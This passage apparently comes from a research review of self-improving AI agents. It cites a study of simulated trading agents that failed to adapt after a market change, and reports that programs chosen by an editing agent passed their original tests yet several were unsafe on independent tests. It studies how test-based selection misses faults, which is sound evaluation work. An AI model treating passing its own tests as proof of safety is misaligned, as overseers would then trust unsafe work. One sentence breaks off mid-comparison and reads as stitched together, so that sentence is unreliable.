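The editors also had unusually good information, because the new rule, its documentation and its tests all arrived together. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which simulated trading agents that learn by storing memories or skills had to notice a change from their results. Each agent had three episodes under one market pattern and two after the pattern changed. None of the methods adapted reliably. The agents often produced updates that would have worked well on new episodes but selected worse ones, much as the permission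 loops did not select repairs they already had.

All the remedies depend on the tests. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the current rules and chose the best one, all 48 choices passed the original tests after 100 edits, but six were unsafe on the independent tests. In one history, the choice was safe on the independent tests at edit 20, unsafe at edit 63, safe again at edit 68 and unsafe again at edit 93. These were four different programs, so the editor had written a new mistake that the current tests did not cover, rather than the archive bringing back an old one.
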